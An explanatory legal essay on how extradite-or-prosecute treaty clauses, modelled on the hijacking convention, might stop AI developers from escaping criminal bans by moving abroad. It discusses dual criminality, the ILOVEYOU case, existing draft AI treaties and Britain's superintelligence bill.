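# Extradite-or-prosecute obligations and safe havens for prohibited AI development

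## Background: safe havens, extradition and the extradite-or-prosecute clause

An extradite-or-prosecute clause requires a state that has joined a treaty and finds a suspect on its territory to either hand the suspect to a state that wants to hold the trial or put the case before its own prosecutors. Lawyers often use the Latin name, *aut dedere aut judicare*. Governments have written such clauses into treaties on hijacking, torture, bribery, cybercrime and many other subjects, but not yet into one on artificial intelligence.

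Suppose a country makes it a crime to train an AI model above a certain size, or to build a system that redesigns and improves itself. The developers move abroad, taking their knowledge, probably their code and possibly a copy of the model, and they can rent computing power remotely. The country they left can keep its arrest warrants open for decades, but its police cannot arrest anyone on another state's soil without that state's consent. If the new host neither hands the developers over nor tries them, it is a haven state. It may think the ban foolish, want the talent, or have no law that covers the conduct, but the suspects are equally safe in each case. Unlike a hijacker, who has usually finished the crime by the time he escapes, an AI developer can continue the prohibited work from abroad.

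### How extradition works

Extradition is the usual way to get a suspect back from another country. The British government's guidance *Extradition* (2023) defines it as the formal process in which one country asks another to return a person to stand trial or serve a sentence. Procedures differ, but Britain's procedure for requests from outside the European Union shows the usual order.

Extradition begins when the state that wants the suspect, called the requesting state, sends a request through an approved channel, such as its embassy. Under *Extradition to category 2 territories*, a part of Britain's Extradition Act 2003, a minister (the Secretary of State) certifies that the request arrived in the proper way and sends it to a judge. The judge can then issue a warrant for the police to arrest the suspect.

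A court hearing follows. The judge must decide whether the law allows extradition for the alleged conduct, and may also have to weigh the evidence. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, the public prosecutor for England and Wales, the test is whether the prosecution's case, taken at its strongest, would be enough for a jury to convict. Britain exempts many states from this test, including the United States, Canada, Australia and the parties to a European extradition convention of 1957.

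If the judge finds no bar, the case goes back to the minister, who decides whether to order the surrender. At this stage the Act forbids the minister to consider human rights, which are for the courts. The suspect can appeal, and the requesting state collects the suspect only after the appeals have run out. The process can fail at any of these points, and the law on when a state may refuse is extensive.

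General international law contains no duty to extradite, so a state has to hand over a suspect to another state only if it has agreed to, normally in a treaty. Britain has extradition relations with more than 100 territories. The Secretary of State may agree to a special arrangement for a single request from anywhere else, or may decline. Some states refuse to extradite anyone without a treaty.

Even where an extradition treaty exists, it may not cover a new crime. AALCO, an intergovernmental body that advises Asian and African states on international law, has described two types of extradition treaty. Some list the offences they cover. Others set a minimum penalty, such as a treaty between Iraq and Turkey that covered any offence both countries punished with at least a year in prison. A list written decades ago will not include training an AI model, and a minimum-penalty treaty would cover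 it only if both countries had made it a crime. So a state that bans an AI activity on its own will probably have almost no partners obliged to extradite suspects at first, however many extradition treaties it has signed.

### From Grotius to the counterfeiters

In *The obligation to extradite or prosecute (aut dedere aut judicare)* (2014), the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of experts that studies and helps to develop international law, traced the host state's choice between two duties to the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius. He held that a state should either punish a guilty person or hand that person over when another state appeals to it. Modern lawyers changed "punish" to "prosecute" because the suspect may be innocent. In Grotius's version, the host state also had neither duty unless another state made a request.

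The principle became a working treaty model through efforts to suppress counterfeiting. In 1925 investigators discovered large-scale counterfeiting of Bank of France notes, and the French government asked the League of Nations for a conference. *International Convention for the Repression of Counterfeiting* (Garner, 1930) described how counterfeiters had been escaping prosecution. Some governments treated counterfeiting as a political offence and so would not extradite for it. Counterfeiting laws and extradition rules also differed between countries. Some countries surrendered their own citizens for trial abroad, while others refused and tried them at home, and neither group was likely to change its practice.

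The 35 states at the conference therefore left most of those practices alone and tried to prevent suspects from using the gaps between them to escape prosecution. The U.S. Department of State's *International Convention for the Suppression of Counterfeiting Currency* reproduces the text, which treats citizens and foreigners separately. A country that does not extradite its own nationals must make those who return after forging money abroad punishable as if they had done it at home. The host country's duty is much weaker for a foreigner who forged money abroad. It applies only if the host's law already allows, as a general rule, the prosecution of crimes committed elsewhere. Even then, it arises only after another state has requested extradition and the host could not agree for a reason unconnected with the offence.

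That left wide gaps. A foreign counterfeiter could remain safely in a country whose courts dealt only with local crimes, or in any country that received no extradition request. India's government opted out of the article on foreigners because, it said, its legislature lacked the power to pass the necessary law. Garner thought the result was a compromise and not entirely satisfactory. Still, it established two practices that later drafters kept, which were to agree on what the crime is and then to oblige each state to make it punishable under domestic law.

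### The hijacking convention and its copies

Hijackers exposed the weakness of the older model because they choose where the aircraft lands. According to a 1982 Commonwealth Secretariat publication, the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, asked for a study in September 1968. A sub-committee of thirteen states wrote the first draft of a treaty in 1969. A conference at The Hague adopted the treaty on 16 December 1970, and it came into force ten months later. A hundred states had joined when the Secretariat wrote.

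The *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft* works as a chain of duties, each of which makes the next one possible:

- Every party must make hijacking punishable by severe penalties.
- Every party must give its courts power over certain hijackings with which it has a link, for example because the aircraft carries its registration or landed on its territory with the hijacker aboard. It must also give them power over a hijacker who is merely present in the country, if it does not extradite that person to one of the states with such a link.
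- The custodial state, meaning the one where the suspect is, must detain the suspect or otherwise prevent flight when the circumstances warrant it. It must look into the facts at once and tell the other states concerned.
- If it does not extradite, it must submit the case to its prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever" and wherever the hijacking took place.

The last of these duties, which lawyers call the Hague formula, would achieve little without the second. A prosecutor who receives a file on a crime that a foreigner committed abroad can do nothing with it if the local courts lack jurisdiction, and the drafters of 1929 had left that obstacle in place wherever it already existed.

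The convention also makes extradition easier without making it compulsory. Hijacking automatically counts as an extraditable offence under every extradition treaty between parties. A state that extradites only under a treaty may treat the convention as one, but need not. The state holding the suspect must either extradite or submit the case to its own prosecutors, who decide whether to bring charges as they would for any serious crime and may decide against it.

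The International Law Commission listed treaties that followed the formula, including those on attacks against diplomats (1973), hostage-taking (1979), the theft of nuclear material (1979), torture (1984), drug trafficking (1988), the bribery of foreign officials (1997), terrorist bombings (1997), organised crime (2000), cybercrime (2001) and corruption (2003). Many changed the wording, sometimes in ways that alter the duty. About three-quarters of the relevant conventions since 1970 use some form of the formula. In 2011 the Commission's special rapporteur, Zdzislaw Galicki, reported that a UN survey had found more than 60 multilateral treaties that pair extradition with prosecution, including those that follow older models.

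The list does not reflect how grave the crimes are. Counterfeiting banknotes has had a clause since 1929, while the Commission noted in 2014 that most crimes against humanity still had none. The Genocide Convention of 1948 also lacks one, and obliges only the state where the genocide happened to hold a trial. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because a clause could cover training a forbidden model without anyone having to show that it is as grave as mass killing. For the treaties on the list, however, governments had first agreed on a definition of the crime, and they have not started to do this for AI.

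### Purpose and standing in customary law

The International Law Commission concluded in 2014 that the clause exists to prevent impunity for people suspected of grave international crimes, "by ensuring that they cannot find refuge in any State". A treaty can only approximate this, because it binds only its parties and states that have not joined remain free to offer refuge.

The gap would close if the duty also existed in customary international law, the rules that bind states in general because states follow them believing that the law requires it. Lawyers disagree about whether it does. In 2011 Galicki proposed a draft article under which the duty could arise from custom, in particular for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Neither the Commission nor the governments that commented on its work liked the proposal. The main objection was that custom may forbid genocide without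 also obliging every state to try or surrender whoever commits it.

The Commission then left open whether the duty is customary, and in its 2014 report it expressly warned against reading the lack of a finding as a finding that the duty is not customary. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, could have settled the matter in 2012, in Belgium's case against Senegal over the former Chadian ruler Hissène Habré, but it held that it had no jurisdiction over that part of the claim. Two of the judges, Ronny Abraham and Serge Sur, wrote that Belgium would have lost on the point anyway.

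The dispute has limited bearing on AI. Even Galicki's draft singled out atrocities that nearly every state already condemns. An offence such as exceeding a compute threshold, a legal limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model, would be new, technical and contested. No plausible reading of customary international law would oblige a state to prosecute it, so the duty would have to come from a treaty and would bind only the parties to that treaty.

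### Universal jurisdiction and bans on states

The extradite-or-prosecute clause requires a state to extradite or prosecute a suspect found in its territory. People often confuse it with universal jurisdiction, which allows a country's courts to try a crime committed abroad even though neither the suspect nor the victim is a national and the crime did the country no harm.

The duty to extradite or prosecute can overlap with universal jurisdiction. Suppose that Canada, Japan and Brazil have all joined an AI treaty with a Hague-style clause, and a Canadian engineer trains a prohibited model in Japan and then settles in Brazil. Brazil can meet its duty by extraditing the engineer to Japan, without trying anyone itself. If it prosecutes instead, its only link to the case is that the engineer lives there, and the International Law Commission would class the trial as an exercise of universal jurisdiction.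 "Presence-based jurisdiction" is a more exact name, since the court's power rests on the suspect being in the country. If the engineer were Brazilian, Brazil could rely on its ordinary jurisdiction over its own citizens. A government that objects to foreign courts pursuing defendants around the world may still accept a duty limited to people found on its territory, for crimes it has agreed to punish.

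Arms-control treaties consist mostly of promises by states not to build something, and if a government breaks one, the remedy is against that government. An extradite-or-prosecute clause instead applies to individuals. It does little to stop a national laboratory from building a forbidden system on government orders, because the state that would have to extradite or prosecute the staff is the one that gave the orders. The International Law Commission faced a version of this difficulty in its 1996 draft code of international crimes and excluded aggression from the extradite-or-prosecute article. To try a foreign leader for aggression, a national court would first have to rule that another state had committed it, and the Commission thought that incompatible with the equality of states. An AI treaty meant to bind both governments and private developers would need both kinds of rule.

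### Where AI stands in December 2026

Calls for limits on AI multiplied in the second half of 2026. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that bills to ban superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people, were before lawmakers in the United States and Britain in September. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning. On 21 September, 22 states, led by Finland and Norway, declared that people must keep control of AI.

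In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) recorded that declaration and set out what campaigners want next. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the risks of AI. The demands include a licensing system, a halt to recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm. Aguirre asked every country to enact these measures. If only some did, an executive could face prison in one country and no penalty in the next, under the same kind of patchwork of laws that counterfeiters once benefited from.

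The United States is the hardest case. President Trump told the UN General Assembly the same week that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The agreement he reached with leading technology executives in September relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press on. A treaty without the United States would leave out the country where several leading developers are headquartered.

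The most definite proposal for an international agreement came on 23 November, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states at an AI safety summit in Barbados to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework with independent oversight for managing AI risks (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that accountability must extend to the companies that build these systems, and again asked states to open negotiations on a binding treaty about autonomous weapons (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

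The weapons talks are a bad sign for that timetable. Ministers had called in September for treaty negotiations to begin at a review conference in November. The Future of Life Institute reported the outcome under the headline *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), and now wants to take the issue to another forum. Those talks covered a narrower subject, which governments had already spent years discussing.

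As of early December 2026, no treaty makes it a crime to build an AI system. There is therefore no covered offence (an activity that a treaty requires its parties to criminalise) to which an extradite-or-prosecute clause could apply. Guterres's framework would not necessarily create one, because states could agree on safety measures, testing and oversight and carry them out through regulators, without making anyone liable to arrest.

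## Working out which escape routes need closing

An extradite-or-prosecute clause applies directly only to people, not to companies, computer files or data centres, and it binds only the states that have joined the treaty. Anyone drafting one for AI therefore has to work out what a developer fleeing a ban would need to take and what kind of state would shelter them.

### What can move

Researchers move most easily, and there are few of them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. They estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. A few dozen departures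 could therefore matter a lot.

A company can change its legal seat, meaning its country of registration, with some paperwork and without moving its staff or machines. Its access to advanced AI can depend on that seat. OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supply advanced AI to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent despite US export controls (Constantin, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, 2026). No state can extradite a company. The extradite-or-prosecute clause can reach its directors, but only if they turn up in a state that has joined the treaty, and punishing the company itself requires a separate rule.

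Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are a file that anyone with access can copy across a border. Arresting the person who copied it does not recover the copy.

Chips are the hardest to move. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says that a leading company would have to take millions of them, whereas smugglers often move a few thousand at a time.

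But the chips may not have to move, because engineers can rent them in another country and run the training remotely. The draft by Scher and colleagues would still let people in non-parties rent chips inside the parties, where inspectors would monitor what the chips were doing. If engineers in a party rented chips in a non-party, no inspector would be at the data centre. Police could easily reach the engineers, but a prosecutor would have to show that they broke local law by operating machines abroad.

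An extradite-or-prosecute clause directly addresses only the movement of people. A treaty also needs export controls and monitoring for chips and model weights, however good its extradition rules are.

### Four kinds of haven state

A suspect can be safe in a country for quite different reasons, and the clause does not work equally well against all of them.

The country may have no relevant law. For AI training, this is true of most of the world today. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identified a cluster of Asia-Pacific jurisdictions, including Japan and Singapore, that govern mainly through non-binding guidance and voluntary tools. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted bills with mandatory obligations. In this sample, jurisdictions with more developed AI industries tended to choose the voluntary approach, though the study could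 not establish whether that holds generally. If it does, the countries without a relevant law are also the ones where a developer would most like to work. A treaty works well against this kind of haven if the country joins, because joining means making the conduct a crime. This also satisfies dual criminality, the rule that a state extradites only for conduct that is a crime in both countries.

A second kind of haven has the law but lacks the capacity to enforce it. Its police may have nobody who can tell a legal training run from an illegal one. The clause still suits such a state, because it can extradite the suspect and leave the trial to a country with more resources, though it has to find and detain the person first. In a later essay on states that stay outside its proposed agreement, MIRI expected small countries to hesitate to join because monitoring would be expensive relative to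 their economies, and suggested that wealthier parties share the cost.

A party may have the law and the means to act but prefer not to, perhaps because it wants the investment. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe a parallel in privacy law. In their account, technology companies captured the Irish privacy regulator and so blocked enforcement of the European Union's data protection rules, even though those rules bound Ireland throughout. The clause lets the other parties complain that such a government has breached an obligation, whereas without it the government would only have refused a request it was free to refuse. The clause does not guarantee a trial, because the Hague formula leaves the decision to charge with the state's own prosecutors, and an unwilling government could open a case without seriously pursuing it.

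An extradite-or-prosecute clause has no force inside a non-party that welcomes developers, but they risk arrest whenever they travel to or through a party. How much this restricts them depends on which states have joined. If the parties include the main financial centres and airport hubs, a founder who needs to raise money and recruit staff will have some difficulty, while a researcher who is content to stay put may hardly notice.

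### What research on regulatory arbitrage has found

Predictions that developers will leave are much easier to find than evidence that they have. This would be regulatory arbitrage, which means placing an activity wherever the rules are lightest. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI has warned that such arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, and talk of a "brain drain" is prominent in industry testimony. The companies giving these warnings want lighter rules, so the warnings are weak evidence. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* makes the same prediction from a more neutral position, but offers no data.

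Lancieri and colleagues treat the problem as a game. A government decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade, and the government then either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad. A company that finds the result too costly can leave the market. With many countries, the game can end in tolerated differences, harmonised rules, one large jurisdiction setting the standard for everyone, or separate national regimes. They expect countries to regulate separately on the issues that matter most to them, such as computing infrastructure, and to cooperate selectively on others. *AI regulation* (Lancieri 2025), the academic article behind this model, adds that harmonisation may come through clubs of countries with similar interests. An AI treaty is also likely to take the form of a club, which would leave many non-parties.

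The model is a way of thinking about relocation and does not measure it, but the research institute GovAI has collected data on a related problem. Its *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines cases where companies released models late in those markets or not at all. It found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act was responsible, although the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the period and were not yet enforceable. Data protection law seemed to be a bigger obstacle in the EU than in the UK, despite broadly similar laws. GovAI attributed this to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of the rules in the EU. That suggests companies respond more to what regulators do than to the text of the law, which is a concern for anyone relying on a clause that parties might not enforce.

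Keeping a product out of a market is very different from moving a laboratory, though. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), on why AI projects never start or end early, describes a closer case, "regulatory flight", where organisations choose not to develop a technology in regions with stricter rules. The sale of digital tokens may be a closer historical parallel. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) studied how these sales shifted to Europe after the US securities regulator issued a warning in July 2017. Sellers could relocate cheaply because people anywhere could buy online. Europe had not changed its own rules at the time, which makes the American warning the more plausible cause, though the study allows for others. A handful of researchers with a good idea are about as mobile as a token seller, but an AI company with its own data centres is far less so.

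Companies also comply with most AI regulation to keep access to a market, an incentive that a ban on training would lack. Bertuzzi and Miller (2026) noted in *AI companies face trans-Atlantic regulatory 'sandwich'* that Europe is such a large and profitable market that it is hard to do without. This pushes companies to comply, and the EU has built on it by applying the AI Act to providers established elsewhere if they intend people in the EU to use their systems' output (quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, 2025). But someone who trains a forbidden model has committed the offence before there is any product, and may never want to sell one in the countries with the ban. They would also have to give up the project to comply with a ban, rather than spend money as they would under ordinary regulation. The temptation to leave is therefore probably stronger than existing research suggests, and the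 threat of losing a market is less useful against it.

### Whether a leading company could leave the United States

Redwood Research considered an American company that wants to escape its government's control altogether. Renting from American cloud providers would leave Washington with a hold over it. The company would therefore need to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including model weights. The president could block most of this without asking Congress, under two existing sets of powers:

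- The Export Administration Regulations cover AI chips. A company that ships its own chips abroad is exporting them even if nobody buys them, and the president can change which items the regulations control.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows the president to freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. This could stop money and model weights. It would probably catch even a company with no chips to move, because relocating almost always involves some deal with a foreigner.

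Violations can lead to prison. The company also could not move abroad unnoticed, since the move would involve hundreds or thousands of staff. It could abandon its assets and start again abroad, but it would lose its American investors and access to any bank that wants to do business in the United States. Chip manufacturers depend on American equipment and software, so the US government could press them to refuse the company's orders. Redwood Research concluded that a company would lose its competitive position by starting again abroad unless it was already far ahead.

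Critics of the essay pointed out that the US government has let Nvidia sell chips to China and let companies build data centres in the Middle East, which suggests it is not very determined to keep computing power at home. The reply was that chip sales benefit American firms and Washington can restrict them later, whereas a company that has left is hard to bring back. Critics also objected that, over several years, the chips already in the country matter less than where new ones go, and that factories outside the United States make most new chips. This seems right, and it means the argument depends heavily on American pressure on foreign suppliers. Critics also doubted that export controls covered model weights.

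Events in 2026 have weakened that last doubt. On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to the head of the AI developer Anthropic. *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI* (Hsiao, 2026) called the letter the most aggressive federal intervention so far against a leading generative AI firm. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reported that the export restriction made Anthropic halt its activities for two weeks, after which it received limited permission to release its Mythos 5 model. In an October interview, a senior Pentagon official recommended export controls as a way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). By late November President Trump was looking to ban American firms from building AI data centres abroad (Hale, 2026, *'We're going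 to keep it all in this country'*).

This may not last. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December, describes a conflict in US policy between striking deals with China and robustly enforcing controls on chips and computing power, and says a middle path is more likely than either.

Redwood Research is probably right that a whole company could not leave the United States against the president's wishes, so exit controls would stop a company from fleeing an American ban. But if other countries adopt a ban and the United States does not, as Trump's rejection of international AI governance suggests, the United States becomes the non-party that welcomes developers, and its exit controls help to keep them there. The controls may also create new destinations. Hsiao linked the June letter to a push in other countries for "sovereign AI", meaning AI under national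 control, and each new national industry could employ researchers who want to leave.

### Researchers who leave on their own

In its essay, Redwood Research accepts that individuals can probably leave and take their private money with them. Former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind, for example, founded the French developer Mistral, and the US government did not object. But Redwood argues that what these people know is probably not enough to compete with companies that kept their chips and code.

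MIRI is more worried than Redwood Research. It argues that if even a few researchers move to non-parties, the superintelligence programmes there will gain disproportionately, and that parties will fear losing talent and handing dangerous expertise to outsiders. The two positions are compatible. Redwood Research asks whether the emigrants could keep up with the leading companies, but under a treaty those companies would have stopped, and the emigrants would only need to reach a fixed level of capability.

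The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations in a training run). By their figures, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to reach that limit. They also cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. If this continued for four years, a capability that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take 10^24 ÷ 3^4, or about 1.2 × 10^22, and the same sixteen chips could reach it in roughly nine days. The resulting model would not be superintelligent, since companies had already trained dozens of models above the limit by mid-2025. But a small team working on better methods could undermine a compute threshold without owning a large data centre.

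Exit controls on companies and chips don't stop researchers from moving to a non-party, which is the route an extradite-or-prosecute clause is designed to close. MIRI wants researchers to know that they risk arrest if they cross the parties' red lines, even after such a move. It also proposes funding safer work for former AI developers, which would make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire. Nobody knows how many would still move, because no country has yet tried a criminal ban.

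### What the existing treaty drafts provide

Given that worry, the draft by Scher and colleagues contains surprisingly little on fugitives, though it has some of the necessary parts. Each party must prevent prohibited research by anyone within its jurisdiction and pass any laws needed to penalise "domestic researchers and organizations". Parties must not fund, host, teach, supply or otherwise assist such research. According to the commentary, this list is meant for work split between countries, such as when a firm's remote worker abroad runs chips in a third country.

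MIRI's essay describes these as duties that "travel with people and organizations", but the treaty text does not quite achieve that. The duty not to assist falls on the parties, which are states. The duty to punish concerns domestic researchers, and it is at best unclear whether that includes a citizen living in a non-party or a foreigner changing planes. No article backs up the threat of arrest by giving courts jurisdiction based on a suspect's presence alone, or by requiring parties to detain suspects or answer extradition requests.

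The rest of the draft does not fill the gap. Its dispute procedure runs between governments, which have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to respond. Its enforcement article lists visa bans among the steps that come before Protective Actions, the draft's term for sabotage or military force against a dangerous project. Visa bans may make arrests harder, because they keep suspects out of the countries that would want to detain them. A state that withdraws must give up its large chip clusters or make them inoperable, but the draft does not cover researchers living in that state. It covers movement across borders in any detail only for whistleblowers, to whom parties must offer asylum and safe transit.

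The compute-cap treaty in Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, is even weaker on individuals. It sets the same 10^24 FLOP ceiling and bans developing, possessing or transferring a model above it, so a person who carried the weights abroad would be dealing in something banned. Parties must report suspected developers to the UN Security Council and investigate credible threats, but the treaty does not require them to make the conduct a crime. Each party regulates developers active under its own jurisdiction, which a developer can leave by moving abroad. The treaty would take effect once two states had ratified it, so almost every country could be a non-party at the start.

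*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and adds a conditional treaty. The treaty would allow training above a threshold subject to audits, but parties would have to pause a project if national AI safety institutes found the risk unacceptable. An offence under this treaty might be continuing after an order to stop, which would require different proof from exceeding the threshold. The most useful provision for dealing with relocation would require cloud companies to check who their customers are and report how much computing power those customers use. This could expose an engineer who rents chips in another country, as long as the cloud company is in a state that has joined the treaty. The treaty leaves enforcement to the parties and has no rule on suspects who go abroad. One of the reviewed proposals would put pressure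 on uncertified states by having certified states restrict trade in AI products with them.

All three drafts deal with relocation by controlling chips, customers or state behaviour. None has an extradition clause, probably because they draw mostly on arms-control treaties such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and not on the hijacking convention and its successors. A clause would be easiest to add to the draft by Scher and colleagues, which already obliges parties to legislate for penalties.

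### An example with four states

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and contains an extradite-or-prosecute clause. States A, B and D have joined the treaty and made such training a crime. State C has not joined and wants an AI industry.

A company registered in State A sets out to train a model ten times over the limit. Its engineers live and work in State B. They rent chips in a data centre in State C and operate them remotely, so the training takes place in C and the finished weights are stored there. The founder then flies abroad to meet investors and changes planes in State D, where a border officer recognises the founder's name.

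State A can act against the company but has nobody in custody. State B can reach the engineers and prosecute them without extraditing anyone, if its law covers work done on machines abroad. State C has broken no promise and has no duty to help. State D had nothing to do with the company or the training, but it must decide whether to detain the founder before the connecting flight leaves.

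## Defining the prohibited AI activity as a crime

The border officer in State D can arrest the founder only if State D's own law makes the conduct a crime, and an extradite-or-prosecute clause does not do that by itself. Until the parties create the covered offence in their own law, a prosecutor has no charge to bring against the founder, and an extradition judge has no domestic offence to compare with the foreign charge. The Philippines faced this problem in 2000 with the suspect in one of the most damaging computer attacks up to that time.

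### The ILOVEYOU case

On 4 May 2000 a computer virus began to spread in e-mails with the subject line "ILOVEYOU". It overwrote files, sent itself to everyone in the victim's address book and tried to steal passwords. Estimates of the damage reached $10 billion.

Investigators had a suspect within days. According to CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook*, internet providers traced the virus to a telephone line in the apartment of Onel de Guzman, a former student at a Philippine computer college. His teachers noticed that the virus resembled a program he had proposed for his thesis, which would steal internet passwords. They had rejected the proposal. Agents of the National Bureau of Investigation (NBI) raided the apartment on 8 May and took 17 diskettes, but found no computer. De Guzman acknowledged that he might have released the virus by accident but would not say whether he had written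 it.

The Philippines had no law against computer crime, so the NBI looked for another law that might apply. It chose a 1998 law against fraud with "access devices", such as credit cards and passwords, which carried up to 20 years in prison. The law had some relevance because the virus collected passwords. But the justice department's chief state counsel advised that the law did not mention hacking, and that a hacker intends to destroy files, not to defraud anyone (Los Angeles Times, *Philippine Law Not Applicable in 'Love Bug' Case, Official Rules*). The NBI still charged de Guzman under that law, and with theft, on 29 June (Nextgov, *Love bug charges dropped*, 2000).

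Prosecutors dropped the whole case on 21 August, after deciding that the access-device law did not apply and that the evidence of theft was too weak. The lack of a computer-crime law was therefore not quite the only reason, although Sosa, a senior Philippine police officer, later said the case was dismissed simply because no law penalised the act.

A suitable bill had been before the Philippine Congress for four years. Cutler (2000) reported in *Philippines / Cyber Law* that the bill had stalled partly because legislators did not understand it. Congress passed it a month after the virus struck, with penalties of up to three years in prison, but the law could not apply to what de Guzman had already done.

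The NBI asked the justice department to revive the charges, without success. The Philippine Star's *FBI still out to get virus man* (2003) reported that the FBI still hoped to charge and extradite de Guzman, who was selling and repairing mobile phones in a Manila mall. He never stood trial in the Philippines or the United States.

### Dual criminality and retroactive punishment

The United States and the Philippines signed an extradition treaty in 1994. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Extradition Treaty with the Philippines* (1996) shows that neither country could refuse to extradite a suspect for being its own citizen. The treaty also had no fixed list of offences that might have left out computer crime. But its dual criminality rule covered only conduct that both countries punished with more than a year in prison, and in May 2000 only American law met that test. Soma, Muther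 and Brissette had already pointed out in *Transnational Extradition for Computer Crimes* (1997) that extradition law responds slowly to new crimes, computer crime in particular.

Under the treaty, courts must ignore differences in what the two countries call an offence or how they classify it, so dual criminality does not require identical statutes. One party could criminalize illegal AI training in its penal code and another in its export-control law, and they could still extradite suspects to each other. The penalty matters more, because if a country punishes illegal training only with a fine, its treaty partners will usually have no duty to extradite anyone for that offence.

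The rule also concerns where the act took place. If it took place outside the requesting state, the US–Philippines treaty obliges the other country to extradite only if its own law would punish an act abroad "in similar circumstances". The Senate committee thought this vague enough to give a reluctant government "wiggle room". The problem would often arise when people train AI remotely.

A state may not convict people of something that was not a crime when they did it, and this rule against retroactive punishment protected de Guzman at home. Most constitutions contain some version of the rule, as does Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on civil liberties. The rule covers the offence but not necessarily extradition arrangements. The US–Philippines extradition treaty applies to crimes committed before it took effect, and the Senate committee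 saw no constitutional problem with this because the acts were already crimes when they were committed.

States differ on the date they use to test dual criminality. In the 1999 case of the former Chilean ruler Augusto Pinochet, Britain's highest court held that the conduct must have been a crime in Britain when it took place. Under that rule, if one country passes its AI law before another, the second can never extradite anyone for acts committed between the two dates.

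A developer who finishes a powerful model the day before the ban and then emigrates has committed no crime by training it. A treaty can still cover what the developer does next if it also criminalises keeping the weights, passing them on or training them further. This conduct continues after the law takes effect, so punishing it is not retroactive.

### What lawmakers have written so far

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, including social scoring, certain kinds of manipulation and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. These administrative fines do not make anyone extraditable. EU countries could add prison terms, but the Act does not require them to. Article 5 also does not forbid training a powerful model.

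Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would go much further. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it, with support from a parliamentary lawyer, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the published draft, defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage British security because it can overcome or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The main offences are:

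- developing such a system, or facilitating its development, either intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk
- intentionally deploying or operating one
- intentionally working on an "ASI precursor accelerant", which initially means automating AI research
- failing, without a reasonable excuse, to take required precautions against dangerous skills, such as an AI system's ability to break into computers on its own

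The first three offences carry up to life imprisonment for individuals. Companies face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. When someone is convicted of developing or deploying a system, the court must also confiscate the model weights, code and hardware involved, and normally destroy them. The fourth offence carries only a fine.

A life sentence easily meets any dual criminality rule, but the draft bill reaches very little conduct abroad. It covers people overseas who direct work in Britain, and projects that carry out a substantial part of their technical or organisational steps there. It expressly excludes activities carried out wholly outside the country. An engineer who leaves London and builds the system in Singapore, using chips located there, commits no British offence. Britain could not request the engineer's extradition, or prosecute if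 the engineer came home. Britain would need to amend the bill before using it to carry out an extradite-or-prosecute clause.

The bill will probably not become law. The government considers it the wrong approach but is exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Bills from individual members very rarely pass without government support (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers have backed this one, and its second reading was set for 13 November (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed controls on training and a power to stop dangerous work among the gaps in British regulation.

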